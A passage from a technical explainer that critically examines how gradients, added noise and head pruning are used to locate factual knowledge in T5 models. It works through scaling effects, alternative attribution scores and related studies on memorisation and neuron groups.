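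The choice of which matrix absorbs the division is also arbitrary. *Talking-Heads Attention* (2020), which proposes a variant of multi-head attention, omits the division too and notes that either the query or the key projection can absorb it. If T5's developers had put it into the key projection, $W_k$ would have started with the larger gradients and the same reasoning would have favoured keys.

Training may have changed these proportions, so the factor of 8 applies only to the untrained model. Anyone with the T5-Large checkpoint can measure the trained matrices, rescale each pair to equal norms without changing the model's answers, and draw the map again. No published study appears to have tried this. If $W_q$ still stood out, its dominance would need another explanation. The scaling would already explain why the pattern stayed the same in the shuffling experiment, because a factor that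 comes from the weights doesn't depend on the target answer.

### Signed or absolute averages

Averaging adds a second problem if the gradients keep their signs. The entries of a product $uv^T$ have an average equal to the average of $u$ times the average of $v$. Write $\bar{u}$ for the average coordinate of a vector $u$. The signed average of the key gradient is then

$$\mathrm{avg}(\nabla W_k) = \sum_i \overline{W_q x_i}\;\, \bar{d_i} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \bar{d_i} = \sum_j g_{ij}\, \bar{x_j}$$

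If all the token vectors have the same average coordinate $m$, then $\bar{d_i} = m \sum_j g_{ij} = 0$, and the signed average for $W_k$ is zero. The example above meets this condition, since $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$ both average 2. Its key gradient has entries as large as 3, but they sum to zero. The average for $W_q$ need not cancel this way, because it contains $\bar{x_i}$ instead of $\bar{d_i}$.

For signed averages, then, Alkhaldi and colleagues would be right that the row-by-row softmax separates queries from keys. But this would be because the key gradients cancel in the average, not because they are small. Real T5 vectors won't meet the condition exactly, because the layer normalisation in the Hugging Face code doesn't subtract the mean from each vector. The key average would then depend only on the differences between the tokens' means, and its size would have to be measured.

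Signed averages are also unreliable because they depend on arbitrary signs in the weights. In the example, flipping the sign of the second row of both $W_q$ and $W_k$ doesn't change the logits, but it changes the signed mean for $W_q$ from 1 to 3.

The paper says only that it took the average of a matrix, not whether the values were signed or absolute. In Alkhaldi's thesis, the map's colour scale runs over positive values, with labels from 0.02 to 0.08, which suggests absolute values. But the thesis has the same labels beside head scores computed from vector lengths, so the program may have rescaled all these numbers for display. Rescaling can inflate the contrast between $W_q$ and $W_k$ even if the averages are absolute, and cancellation can inflate it further if they are signed.

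### The small gradients of values and feed-forward layers

This argument explains only the contrast between queries and keys, not why $W_v$, $W_o$ and the feed-forward matrices show so little gradient. Rescaling $W_v$ against $W_o$ also leaves the model's output unchanged, as does rescaling one feed-forward matrix of T5-Large against the other, but this makes one gradient larger and the other smaller. In the T5 map, both matrices in each pair show little gradient.

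Part of the explanation could be that an average over a large matrix hides a concentrated gradient. The feed-forward layer of T5-Large has 4,096 hidden units, and a unit that outputs zero for a token gets no gradient from that token in either matrix. If one unit had gradients of 1 in all its weights and the other units had none, the average over the matrix would be 1/4,096, or about 0.00024. The average could easily be close to zero even when a fact depends on a few hidden units. This is only a possibility, since Alkhaldi and colleagues report no maxima for these matrices, but it is a reason not to conclude from the averages that feed-forward layers are irrelevant to the answers.

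### Other scores built from gradients

Norms and mean absolute values prevent positive and negative gradients from cancelling, and they take no more computation than the original method. The largest absolute gradient in a matrix also avoids the dilution just described. All of these measures still change under rescaling, so they are better for comparing the same matrix across questions than for comparing $W_q$ with $W_k$.

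**Gradient times activation** estimates what would happen if a component's output $a$ were zero. For a small change, the loss would rise by about

$$L(0) - L(a) \approx -\,a \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

Rescaling doesn't affect this score, and one backward pass computes it for every component. A common score for ranking attention heads, the gradient of a gate on the head's output, is equivalent. The weakness of both is that gradients reliably predict only the effects of small changes, and removing a component is usually not a small change.

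The error can be large, as in the made-up network from the beginning, where two feed-forward layers each add 4 points to the score of "Tokyo". With both layers working, the network gives "Tokyo" a probability of 99.3%, so the loss is nearly flat and the gradient is −0.0067. Multiplying the gradient by the 4 points from one layer gives a predicted rise in loss of 0.027 when that layer is removed. The actual rise is 0.31, over ten times as much. When both layers are removed, the predicted rise is 0.054 and the actual rise is 3.04.

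**Integrated gradients** deal with this by adding up gradients along a path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The experimenter picks a baseline $a'$, often zero, moves the activations gradually from the baseline to their real values, and averages the gradient on the way. The score of activation $k$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_k = (a_k - a'_k) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_k}\bigl(a' + t\,(a - a')\bigr)\, dt$$

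The scores add up to the difference in loss between the baseline and the real activations. In the made-up network, the two feed-forward layers each score −1.52, so each accounts for half of the 3.04 reduction in loss. Neither layer looks unimportant just because the other is there. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over a few points. Four evenly spaced points give 1.518 here, though a deep network usually needs more.

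The results depend on the baseline, and zero may be a state that the model never reaches in normal use. Cost is another limitation. Suppose an experimenter wants scores for the hidden units of T5-Large, as research on "knowledge neurons" does for other models, and uses 20 points per path. Because later activations depend on earlier ones, the usual approach takes one layer at a time, so 48 feed-forward layers need 960 backward passes per question, compared with one for the plain gradient. Yu and Ananiadou, in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, cite this kind of cost as a reason to use scores that need no backward pass. Theirs measures how much a unit's output $v$ raises the log probability of the answer $w$ when added to the running total $h$:

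$$\log p(w \mid h + v) - \log p(w \mid h)$$

Yu and Ananiadou compute their score by passing each vector directly through the model's output matrix, ignoring the layers in between. They compared it with seven other scores that take similarly little compute, using two decoder-only models, GPT2-large and Llama-7B. For each score, they set the ten highest-ranked feed-forward units to zero and measured how far the right answer fell. It fell furthest when they used their own score to choose the units. In T5, the score would work only in the decoder, because the encoder's outputs are never added to the running total from which T5 predicts the answer. The method also needs a separate score for units that help mainly by activating others.

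**Attribution patching** uses gradients to estimate the effect of restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run, as causal tracing does. For a measure $m$ such as the logit difference, the estimated effect is

$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupt}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{corrupt}}$$

If the clean question asks about Japan and the corrupted one about Malaysia, the difference between the activations isolates what the country contributes. This makes attribution patching better suited to locating a fact than the plain gradient, which also responds to everything else the model needs to produce an answer. It also needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of questions, while restoring each of T5-Large's 1,152 heads and 48 feed-forward layers in turn takes 1,200 runs.

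The estimate is still linear, so it can be badly wrong for queries and keys, which pass through a softmax. In the two-token example, the logits are 19 and 9, so the head puts 99.995% of its weight on the first token. If the query token changes from $(3,1)$ to $(1,3)$, the logits become 9 and 11 and the weight on the first token falls to 12%. A linear estimate predicts a fall of only 0.05 percentage points, because the softmax is almost flat at the original logits. An experimenter can fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly for each changed query or key and using the gradient only for the computation after the softmax.

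For T5, attribution patching with this correction is probably the best way to screen the heads first, and integrated gradients are worth the extra computation when redundant components are likely. Either way, an experimenter should check the top-ranked components by changing them.

### Gradients of memorised paragraphs

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) did include such a check in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*. They studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small decoder-only model with 12 layers, whose training text, the Pile, is public. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of 13,450 training paragraphs and let it continue. It reproduced the next 50 tokens perfectly for 442 paragraphs, which they call memorised. For comparison, they used 12,422 paragraphs on which the model got at most the first 10 tokens right.

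For each weight matrix, they took the largest absolute gradient and averaged it over 50 paragraphs of each kind. Paragraphs the model hadn't memorised had larger gradients overall, as their higher loss would suggest. Memorised paragraphs had relatively more of their gradient in the lower layers. (The abstract and main text agree on this, but a figure caption has it reversed.) The value matrix of one head in layer 1, rather than a query matrix, stood out most. That head attends mainly to rare words in the paragraph. This doesn't contradict the T5 result, because the model, task and method of summarising gradients all differ, but it shows that large query gradients are not a general rule.

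Stoehr and colleagues then tried to make the model forget a memorised paragraph. They trained it for 10 steps to raise its loss on that paragraph while keeping its predictions on other paragraphs the same, and varied which weights could change. The scores below are the average number of tokens, out of 50, that matched the model's original continuation before the first difference.

| Weights allowed to change | Memorised paragraphs | Other paragraphs |
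|---|---|---|
| All | 26.90 | 45.11 |
| The 0.1% with the largest gradients | 26.75 | 45.84 |
| A random 0.1% | 49.80 | 44.86 |

Changing one weight in a thousand worked as well as changing all of them, provided that the weights were selected using gradients. This worked less well for replacing the paragraph with a different continuation, leaving 33.65 tokens of the original, compared with 25.65 when all the weights could change.

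A large gradient means by definition that a small change to that weight has a large effect on the training objective. The method therefore selects the weights that are most useful for forgetting, so it is unsurprising that they work better than random weights. It is informative that so few were enough, but they may not be the weights that store the paragraph. When Stoehr and colleagues restored activations instead of measuring gradients, the results pointed to other components.

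## Adding noise to components and measuring lost accuracy

After measuring gradients, Alkhaldi and colleagues added noise to T5-Large while it answered questions. The noise can be as large as the experimenter likes. The test also shows what the correct answers depend on, because exact match falls only when noise makes a right answer wrong.

### The test on T5-Large

The test has three steps:

1. Choose the queries, the keys, the values or the feed-forward outputs.
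2. While the model runs on the Natural Questions set, add a random number to every entry of those vectors. The random numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. Compute exact match and compare it with 29.03%, the score without noise.

Alkhaldi and colleagues repeated this with larger values of $\sigma$, up to 8. Noise in the queries lowered the score much faster than noise anywhere else, and noise in the feed-forward outputs lowered it the least. They concluded that queries matter most for both right and wrong answers.

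The paper shows the scores as curves on a graph and gives only the baseline as a number. It doesn't say, for example, how many points T5 loses at $\sigma = 1$. Nor does it say how often they redrew the noise, though this probably matters little for the overall score. If every question gets its own noise, the score varies between repeats with a standard deviation of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{3610}} \approx 0.0083$$

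or 0.83 points. For a single question, one draw says very little, because the model might keep the answer under one draw and lose it under the next.

The test compares kinds of component. The paper mentions no restriction to particular layers, so the query noise was presumably added to all 72 attention layers at once and the feed-forward noise to all 48 feed-forward layers. A drop in accuracy under query noise therefore doesn't show which layers' queries matter, or whether "Tokyo" depends on different layers' queries than "Kuala Lumpur" does.

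### Why the same noise hits queries harder

Suppose a head chooses between two tokens with keys $k_1$ and $k_2$. The difference between their attention logits is $q \cdot (k_1 - k_2)$, and it decides how the head divides its weight. Noise in the query, or independent noise in the two keys, disturbs this difference with a standard deviation of

$$\text{query noise: } \sigma \lVert k_1 - k_2 \rVert \qquad\qquad \text{key noise: } \sqrt{2}\,\sigma \lVert q \rVert$$

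The damage from query noise depends on the distance between the keys, and the damage from key noise depends on the length of the query. With a query of length 1, two keys 8 apart and $\sigma = 0.5$, the difference between the two tokens' attention logits has a standard deviation of 4 under query noise and 0.71 under key noise. If the first token's logit is 3 higher without noise, query noise reverses the order in about 23% of draws, and key noise does so in about one in 90,000.

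This gap comes entirely from the lengths. As with the gradients, lengthening the queries and shortening the keys by the same factor leaves every logit unchanged, but it can remove the gap or reverse it:

| Query length | Distance between keys | Disturbance from query noise | Disturbance from key noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 2.38 | 3.36 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.66 |

Without noise, all three versions of the head behave identically.

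The top row is close to T5-Large before training. With the initial weights given earlier, and inputs whose entries have a typical size of 1, query entries have a typical size of 0.125 and key entries 1. Both vectors have 64 entries, so a query has a length of about 1 and a key about 8. Two unrelated keys are then about 11.3 apart, and query noise disturbs the logits 8 times as much as key noise. The expected ratio between the gradients of $W_q$ and $W_k$ was also 8.

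An untrained T5-Large, which stores no facts, would therefore seem to depend more on queries than on keys in both tests. Training may have changed the relative size of queries and keys, but Alkhaldi and colleagues don't report the sizes of the trained vectors. Both tests depend on this ratio, so the noise test doesn't independently confirm the gradient result.

### Values and feed-forward outputs

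Attention partly averages out noise added to value vectors. If a head spreads its weight evenly over 10 tokens, independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in their value vectors shrinks to $\sigma/\sqrt{10}$, or about $0.32\sigma$, in the head's output. The noise doesn't shrink if the head puts all its weight on one token.

Feed-forward noise is added directly to the running total that the residual connections carry from layer to layer. Independent noise from the encoder's 24 feed-forward layers would build up to about $\sqrt{24}\,\sigma \approx 4.9\sigma$, ignoring how later layers respond. But T5 divides the running total by its typical size before passing it to each component, so the effect of the noise depends on its size relative to the total. At $\sigma = 1$, the accumulated noise would be about as large as the total if the total's entries had a typical size of 5, but only a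 tenth as large if they had a typical size of 50. Feed-forward noise could therefore be harmless simply because the running total is large.

Published measurements of these sizes are hard to find. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, set the variance of their noise to 4 (a standard deviation of 2) to match the magnitude of T5's neuron activations. Those neurons are the hidden units between the two feed-forward matrices, whereas Alkhaldi and colleagues added noise to the output.

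Alkhaldi and colleagues credit the resilience of the feed-forward layers to dropout. This training method sets a random share $p$ of a vector's entries to zero and divides the rest by $1-p$, so that the average stays the same. An entry of size $a$ then varies with a standard deviation of

$$|a|\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

At T5's dropout rate of 10%, this is a third of the entry's size. Dropout could have made T5 robust to noise in proportion to its activations, so the damage at a fixed $\sigma$ would again depend on the size of the activations. But Raffel and colleagues also applied dropout to the outputs of attention layers, so it isn't clear why dropout would protect feed-forward layers in particular. Comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout would test this explanation.

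A recent experiment on other models shows how much a fixed $\sigma$ can mislead. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the attention and feed-forward outputs of eight decoder-only models while the models read one sentence of a prompt. They then asked an easy question, such as which of two sentences was about animals, and increased the disturbance until accuracy fell below 95%. The table gives the last level before that drop for four of the models. Its final column uses the formula above to convert the dropout rate into noise relative to the size of each entry.

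| Model | Largest tolerated $\sigma$ | Largest tolerated dropout rate | Dropout as relative noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.004 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.010 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.22 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.27 | 0.86 | 2.48 |

Mistral and Qwen3-32B tolerate nearly the same dropout rate, but Qwen3-32B tolerates 55 times as much fixed noise, most likely because its activations are much larger. Differences in activation size would also skew a fixed-noise comparison between two components of one model.

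### What the average damage measures

Suppose $a$ holds a component's activations and $z$ is a vector of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. For small $\sigma$, the loss after adding noise is approximately

$$L(a + \sigma z) \approx L(a) + \sigma\, g^{T} z + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, z^{T} H z$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activations move. Each entry of $z$ is as likely to be positive as negative, so the gradient term averages to zero. In the last term, products of two different entries also average to zero, and each squared entry averages to 1. That leaves

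$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(a + \sigma z)\right] - L(a) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, \mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. For small noise, then, the average damage measures the curvature of the loss. The gradient affects only how much the result varies between draws, with a standard deviation of about $\sigma \lVert g \rVert$.

A component can therefore have zero gradient and still be sensitive to noise. Suppose the loss is $0.1 + 50(a-1)^2$ and the activation $a$ equals 1. The gradient is zero there, but the second derivative is 100, so noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ raises the loss by 0.5 on average. If a second activation has a gradient of 0.5 and no curvature, the same noise moves the loss up or down by about 0.05 per draw but doesn't change it on average. Ranking by gradient size would put the second activation above the first, while ranking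 by the average loss added by noise would reverse the order.

The two methods also weight questions differently. If "Tokyo" and "London" are the only candidates and the noise goes directly into their output logits, the trace is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of "Tokyo".

| Probability of the right answer | Gradient on its logit | Trace of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
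| 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | −0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.02 |

The gradient is largest for confident mistakes, while noise most affects borderline answers. But results from adding noise still depend on scale, as gradients do. If queries become $c$ times longer and keys $c$ times shorter, the trace for the queries falls by a factor of $c^2$.

The formula covers only the low end of their graph. At $\sigma = 8$, the noise is 64 times the typical size of an untrained query's entries. Large noise can also cause damage that neither the gradient nor the curvature predicts. If a head scores one of two tokens 7 logits above the other, it gives that token 99.9% of its weight, and small changes to the query make almost no difference. But if the two tokens' keys are 8 apart and $\sigma = 1$, query noise reverses their order in about 19% of draws.

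### Making the comparison fairer

The simplest improvement is to scale the noise to each component. Kübler, Jäger and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Quantization for Tabular Foundation Models*, did this for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They wanted to know how well its attention tolerates the errors from storing numbers in 8 bits. For a head whose queries, keys or values have a root mean square $r$, they add noise with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon r$, with $\varepsilon$ between about 0.03 and 0.13. Substituting $\sigma = \varepsilon r$ into the earlier result gives

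$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta L\right] \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2 r^2}{2}\, \mathrm{tr}(H)$$

When queries become $c$ times longer, $r^2$ grows by $c^2$ and the trace shrinks by $c^2$, so the expected damage stays the same.

With this scaling, noise in the queries disturbs the logits as much as noise in the keys, provided the keys are unrelated and have the same length. For untrained T5-Large, with noise at half the typical size, the disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.71 in both cases. A fair test would therefore show little difference between queries and keys in many heads, regardless of which facts the model has learned. Comparing one head with another, or queries and keys with values, would be more useful.

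The root mean square can also be a poor guide to the size of a component's activations. A large constant part shared by all the keys in a head increases their root mean square but doesn't affect the attention weights. Subtracting the average key before measuring the spread would fix this. Rare extreme values are harder to deal with. *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU* (Liu, 2026) measured them in a 300-million-parameter decoder-only model using excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution and grows with the share of extreme values. In the most extreme channel of each layer, excess kurtosis averaged about 36 for the inputs to queries, keys and values, and 1,921 for the input to the last feed-forward matrix.

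Suppose a hidden unit outputs 1 for most tokens and 640 for one token in 4,096. Its root mean square is about 10, so noise at 10% of that is as large as the unit's normal output. Liu's model multiplies two vectors inside each feed-forward layer, which can create such extremes. T5v1.1-xxl has a similar design, but T5-Large does not. *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) scales the noise separately for each token, so one extreme token doesn't set the noise level for the others.

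That paper also uses the same three noise draws for both models it compares, so a lucky draw is less likely to favour one of them. For T5, an experimenter must decide whether to redraw the noise for each token of the answer. The keys and values in cross-attention normally stay the same while the decoder writes "Kuala" and then "Lumpur", but redrawing their noise would make them differ between the two steps. Kübler and colleagues found that their model tolerated noise much better when two linked attention steps received the same noisy keys and values than when each received its own. T5 links its steps differently, but the choice could matter there too.

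Adding noise to one layer at a time would show where the model is sensitive to it. T5-Large has 72 attention layers with three kinds of vector each, plus 48 feed-forward layers, which makes 264 conditions. Using only the roughly 1,048 questions that T5-Large answers correctly, one random draw at one noise level takes about 277,000 runs, which is feasible for a model of its size. Early layers might look more important than they are, because their noise passes through more of the network and has more chances to disrupt the output.

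To separate factual recall from general damage, the experimenter needs a control task that requires no stored facts. One example is the animal question that Fornasiere and colleagues used, whose prompt contains everything needed for the answer. If query noise lowered accuracy on that task as much as on closed-book questions, T5 would depend on its queries to read input in general. A T5 trained only on closed-book questions may not follow such a prompt, so the comparison is meaningful only if the model's accuracy on the control task is high enough without noise.

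Replacing a component's output instead of adding noise to it avoids having to choose $\sigma$. Using the average output over many questions removes what is specific to the current one, but an average of vectors that point in different directions can be unusually short. Using the output from another question avoids this problem because that output has a natural size. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) uses a similar method to test gates that should filter noise out of attention. It disturbs a head's value vectors using the direction of a value vector from the same head, usually from another text, and compares the effect with that of plain Gaussian noise.

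In T5, an experimenter could take a head's output for "What is the capital of Malaysia?" and insert it while the model answers the question about Japan. If the answer changed to "Kuala Lumpur", the head would be passing on information about the country or its capital. If the answer changed to nonsense, the replacement would have caused more general damage. Causal tracing also swaps activations between runs, but it adds the noise to the input.

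### Noise in groups of feed-forward neurons

Zhang and colleagues used noise to compare parts of the same kind within T5. They divided the hidden units, or neurons, in each feed-forward layer into 96 groups, using an existing method that looks for correlations between neurons. The grouping leaves T5's weights and outputs unchanged.

They scored every neuron by how well its activation alone separated the two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, in each of four datasets. Then they summed the scores within each group of neurons and added noise with a variance of 4 to the highest-scoring groups in the last four layers. They tested the model on those four datasets and five others, and averaged the results over five runs.

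Adding noise to 10% of the groups in those layers, or about 3% of all groups in the model, cut average accuracy by nearly 30%, to about the level of random guessing. When Zhang and colleagues disturbed more than 6% of the neurons, noise in whole groups did more damage than noise in the same number of individual neurons. They conclude that the neurons in a group work together.

This may be consistent with the result that feed-forward layers tolerate noise best, because the noise here enters at a different point, before the second feed-forward matrix, which can amplify it. Many hidden units also output exactly zero for a given token. Noise switches these units on and makes some of them negative, which never happens in normal use, so some of the damage may come from false signals rather than from the loss of useful ones. The comparison with individual neurons, which received the same noise,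 suggests that the choice of neurons also mattered.

All nine datasets were classification tasks, in which the model picks one of a few labels and the input text usually contains the information it needs. None tested closed-book question answering. The result shows that T5's performance on such classification tasks can depend on a small share of its feed-forward neurons, but a fact such as the capital of Japan may depend on different neurons.

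In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues looked for neurons related to facts. They took true statements covering 39 relations from Wikidata, a public database, and made false versions by replacing one of the two entities in each. In T5, 21.4% of the groups of neurons contained significantly more neurons that separated true from false than expected by chance, compared with 6.1% when the neurons were grouped at random. This is a correlation, since a neuron can respond differently to true and false statements without affecting any answer. To test whether T5's answers depend on these groups, one could add noise to them while it answers closed-book questions and compare the drop in accuracy with that from adding noise to equally active groups of the same size.

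## Removing heads and feed-forward layers

Removing a component sets its output to zero, so unlike with noise, there is no amount to choose. Alkhaldi and colleagues removed attention heads from all three T5 models to test whether some heads matter more than others. They also removed heads or feed-forward layers from only the encoder or only the decoder to find out what each half contributes to an answer.

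### The pruning loop

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, had developed the method on a translation model and on BERT, an encoder-only model. It puts a gate $\xi_h$ on the output of each head:

$$Z^h = \xi_h\,\alpha^h V^h$$

A gate of 1 leaves the head as it was, and a gate of 0 removes it. Alkhaldi and colleagues then repeat four steps:

1. Run the model on the questions and give every head an importance score.
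2. Set the gates of 10% of the heads to 0, starting with the lowest scores (or, in a separate experiment, the highest).
3. Measure exact match.
4. Score the remaining heads again in the damaged model, and return to step 2.

Each round removes about 115 of T5-Large's 1,152 heads. If the least important heads are removed first, the rounds stop once exact match falls below 90% of its original value, which is about 26.1% for T5-Large. If the most important heads are removed first, the rounds stop after half the heads are gone.

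Re-scoring the heads matters because a head's importance depends on which others remain. If two heads supply the same information, both may get low scores, but removing one makes the other essential. Re-scoring detects this only if the two heads aren't removed in the same round.

### Four ways to score a head

**Random scores** are the control. If all heads mattered equally, no other score should beat them.

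**The gate gradient** comes from Michel and colleagues:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^T\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

Here $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is what the head adds to the running total on question $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over questions. The formula multiplies the gradient by the activation, which gives a linear estimate of the effect of removing the head. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial, because without it gradients of opposite sign on different questions cancel.

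**Averaged gradients** are the score that Alkhaldi and colleagues introduced:

$$G_h = \mathrm{avg}(\nabla W_q^h) + \mathrm{avg}(\nabla W_k^h) + \mathrm{avg}(\nabla W_v^h)$$

Nearly all of this comes from the $W_q$ term, and leaving out the other two hardly changes the map of scores. Rescaling $W_q$ relative to $W_k$ changes the result, as it does for the gradient map.

**The norm** adds up the lengths of a head's output vectors over the $n$ tokens:

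$$N_h = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert z_t^h \rVert$$

The score uses no gradients, so a head with large output vectors scores highly whether or not they help the answer. It also leaves out $W_o$, the matrix applied next, which may shrink those vectors to almost nothing.

### Sorting and normalising the scores

Which 10% of heads are removed also depends on how the heads are grouped for ranking. **Local sorting** ranks encoder self-attention, decoder self-attention and cross-attention heads separately and removes an equal number from each group. **Global sorting** ranks all the heads together, so a round might remove many decoder heads and hardly any encoder heads.

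Global sorting works only if the scores are comparable across the three kinds of attention, and norm scores are not comparable. An encoder head produces one vector per question token, while a decoder head produces one per answer token. With a question of 10 tokens and an answer of 3, the encoder head's sum has over three times as many terms. If the vectors are equal in magnitude, global sorting will remove the decoder heads first because the answer is shorter than the question.

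**Normalisation by layer** divides each score by the combined size of the scores in its layer:

$$\tilde{I}_{\ell,h} = \frac{I_{\ell,h}}{\sqrt{\sum_j I_{\ell,j}^2}}$$

(This is unrelated to the layer normalisation inside the network.) The table gives made-up scores for two layers with two heads each.

| Head | Raw score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Layer 3, head 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
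| Layer 20, head 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Layer 20, head 2 | 3 | 0.6 |

Removing half of these heads by raw score would leave layer 3 with none, while using the normalised scores would remove the second head from each layer. Normalising prevents one layer from losing all its heads, but it discards any real difference in importance between layers.

### Which score works best

A good importance score keeps accuracy high for as long as possible when the least important heads are removed first. On T5-Large, global sorting usually did worse than removing heads at random. Normalising by layer also hurt, and the gate gradient did little better than random removal. Averaged gradients with local sorting and no normalisation worked best.

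Alkhaldi and colleagues say the gate gradient did poorly because it favours heads with high attention scores and ignores vector lengths. But attention weights sum to 1 for each query in every head, so no head can have more total attention than another. The formula also contains the head's whole output, including its length. Another possible explanation is that positive and negative gradients cancelled, because they describe the score as the gradient of the gate and don't mention taking its absolute value.

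The experiments on the two larger models compared only averaged gradients and the norm. Normalisation helped averaged gradients more in models with more heads per layer. Without it, the larger models' later layers got higher importance scores, so pruning mostly removed heads from early layers. The gap in task score between runs with and without normalisation was widest when 50–60% of the heads remained. A run could reach 60% only if it kept at least 90% of its original task score after losing 30% of its heads. The graphs for the larger models have no random baseline, so they don't show how much of this retained performance depended on choosing the right heads.

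If an importance score is good, removing the highest-scoring heads first makes accuracy collapse quickly. Alkhaldi and colleagues used only unnormalised scores for this test because normalising by layer lost information about which heads matter most.

| Model | Best score, least important first | Best score, most important first |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | Averaged gradients | Norm |
| T5-11b | Norm, slightly ahead of normalised averaged gradients | About equal, but averaged gradients on TriviaQA |
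| T5v1.1-xxl | Averaged gradients, with the norm close behind | Averaged gradients |

On T5-Large, one score is better at finding the heads the model can work without and another is better at finding the heads it needs, so neither reliably ranks all the heads.

Alkhaldi and colleagues suggest that hidden size, the length of a token's vector, explains why averaged gradients overtake the norm in the last column. The hidden size of T5v1.1-xxl is four times that of T5-Large, so the average covers more gradients and may indicate importance better. They call this a conjecture and say testing it would cost more than a university laboratory can afford.

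Hidden size alone doesn't explain the results for all three models, because T5-11b has the same hidden size as T5-Large but shows no clear winner. The number of gradients in each average fits the results better. A head's query matrix has 65,536 entries in T5-Large, 131,072 in T5-11b and 262,144 in T5v1.1-xxl, the same order as the results. But T5v1.1-xxl also has a different feed-forward design and different pre-training, and three models are too few to separate these factors.

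### The same heads for different datasets

To test whether the important heads depend on the questions, Alkhaldi and colleagues made one map of averaged gradients for each dataset. They then pruned the most important heads according to each map and tested the model on each dataset. Pruning with another dataset's map lowered accuracy about as fast as pruning with the dataset's own map, and both lowered it much faster than removing heads at random.

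This makes overfitting an unlikely explanation for the pruning results, because heads that matter for one set of questions only by chance would not also matter for another.

They attribute the similarity to pre-training, which they see as the source of the stored knowledge. But quiz questions and web queries mostly ask about different facts, so a map of where particular facts are stored should change with the dataset. Heads that T5 needs for any question, perhaps to read it or to produce a short answer, would also produce this similarity. Michel and colleagues found a similar overlap in models that weren't answering factual questions. They removed single heads from their translation model and from a BERT model that classified whether one sentence follows from another. For each model, the effects of removing a head on two test sets had a correlation above 0.5.

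### Maps for different types of answer

Alkhaldi and colleagues also split T5-Large's map by the type of the correct answer. They used a program that labels names, dates and similar expressions, which gave 19 categories, including one for miscellaneous answers. They then added up the scores within each kind of attention and compared the categories using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_{a} P_a \ln\frac{P_a}{Q_a}$$

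$P_a$ and $Q_a$ are the shares of importance that attention kind $a$ has for two answer types. If the three kinds have shares of 50%, 20% and 30% for places, and 40%, 30% and 30% for dates, the divergence is about 0.03. It is zero when the shares are identical. The colour scale in Alkhaldi's thesis runs from 0 to 0.3.

Similar types had similar maps. The maps for countries and cities resembled those for other locations and buildings, the maps for the various kinds of number resembled each other, and the map for dates resembled the one for times. Alkhaldi and colleagues conclude that T5 stores similar entities in similar places.

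The comparison is too coarse to support this, because it reduces each map to three shares. Two answer types could use entirely different heads and still have a divergence of zero. Alkhaldi and colleagues also compared individual heads and layers, but report that the results weren't meaningful. Similar types of answer also have a similar form. Dates, for example, are mostly short strings of digits and month names, which could affect how much the decoder matters even if T5 stored each date in a different place. A direct test would be to remove the heads that score highest for dates and check whether this harms answers about dates more than answers about places, but the paper doesn't report one.

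### What the encoder and the decoder contribute

Alkhaldi and colleagues tested the encoder and decoder by removing components from one or the other until exact match had fallen by about 10 points. They then compared each output with the model's original output. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Removed | Same answer | Some text in common | No text in common | No text in common, as a share of changed answers |
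|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention heads | 36.70% | 10.39% | 52.91% | 84% |
| Encoder feed-forward layers | 43.32% | 11.16% | 45.51% | 80% |
| Decoder self-attention heads | 54.49% | 23.74% | 21.77% | 48% |
| Decoder feed-forward layers | 46.15% | 25.51% | 28.34% | 53% |

Removing encoder heads changed the answer "Sheryl Crow" to "Elton John", while removing decoder heads changed "Jason Flemyng" to "Jason Fle". Alkhaldi and colleagues conclude that the encoder finds the entity and the decoder generates its name. They saw no special pattern when they removed only cross-attention heads.

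The difference remains when only changed answers are counted, so it isn't just that encoder damage changes more answers. But about half of the changed answers after decoder damage also had no text in common with the original, which is a lot if the decoder only spells out names. Answers that share text can also refer to different entities. In one of the paper's examples, decoder damage changed "John Kramer" to "John C. J. Miller", who is presumably someone else.

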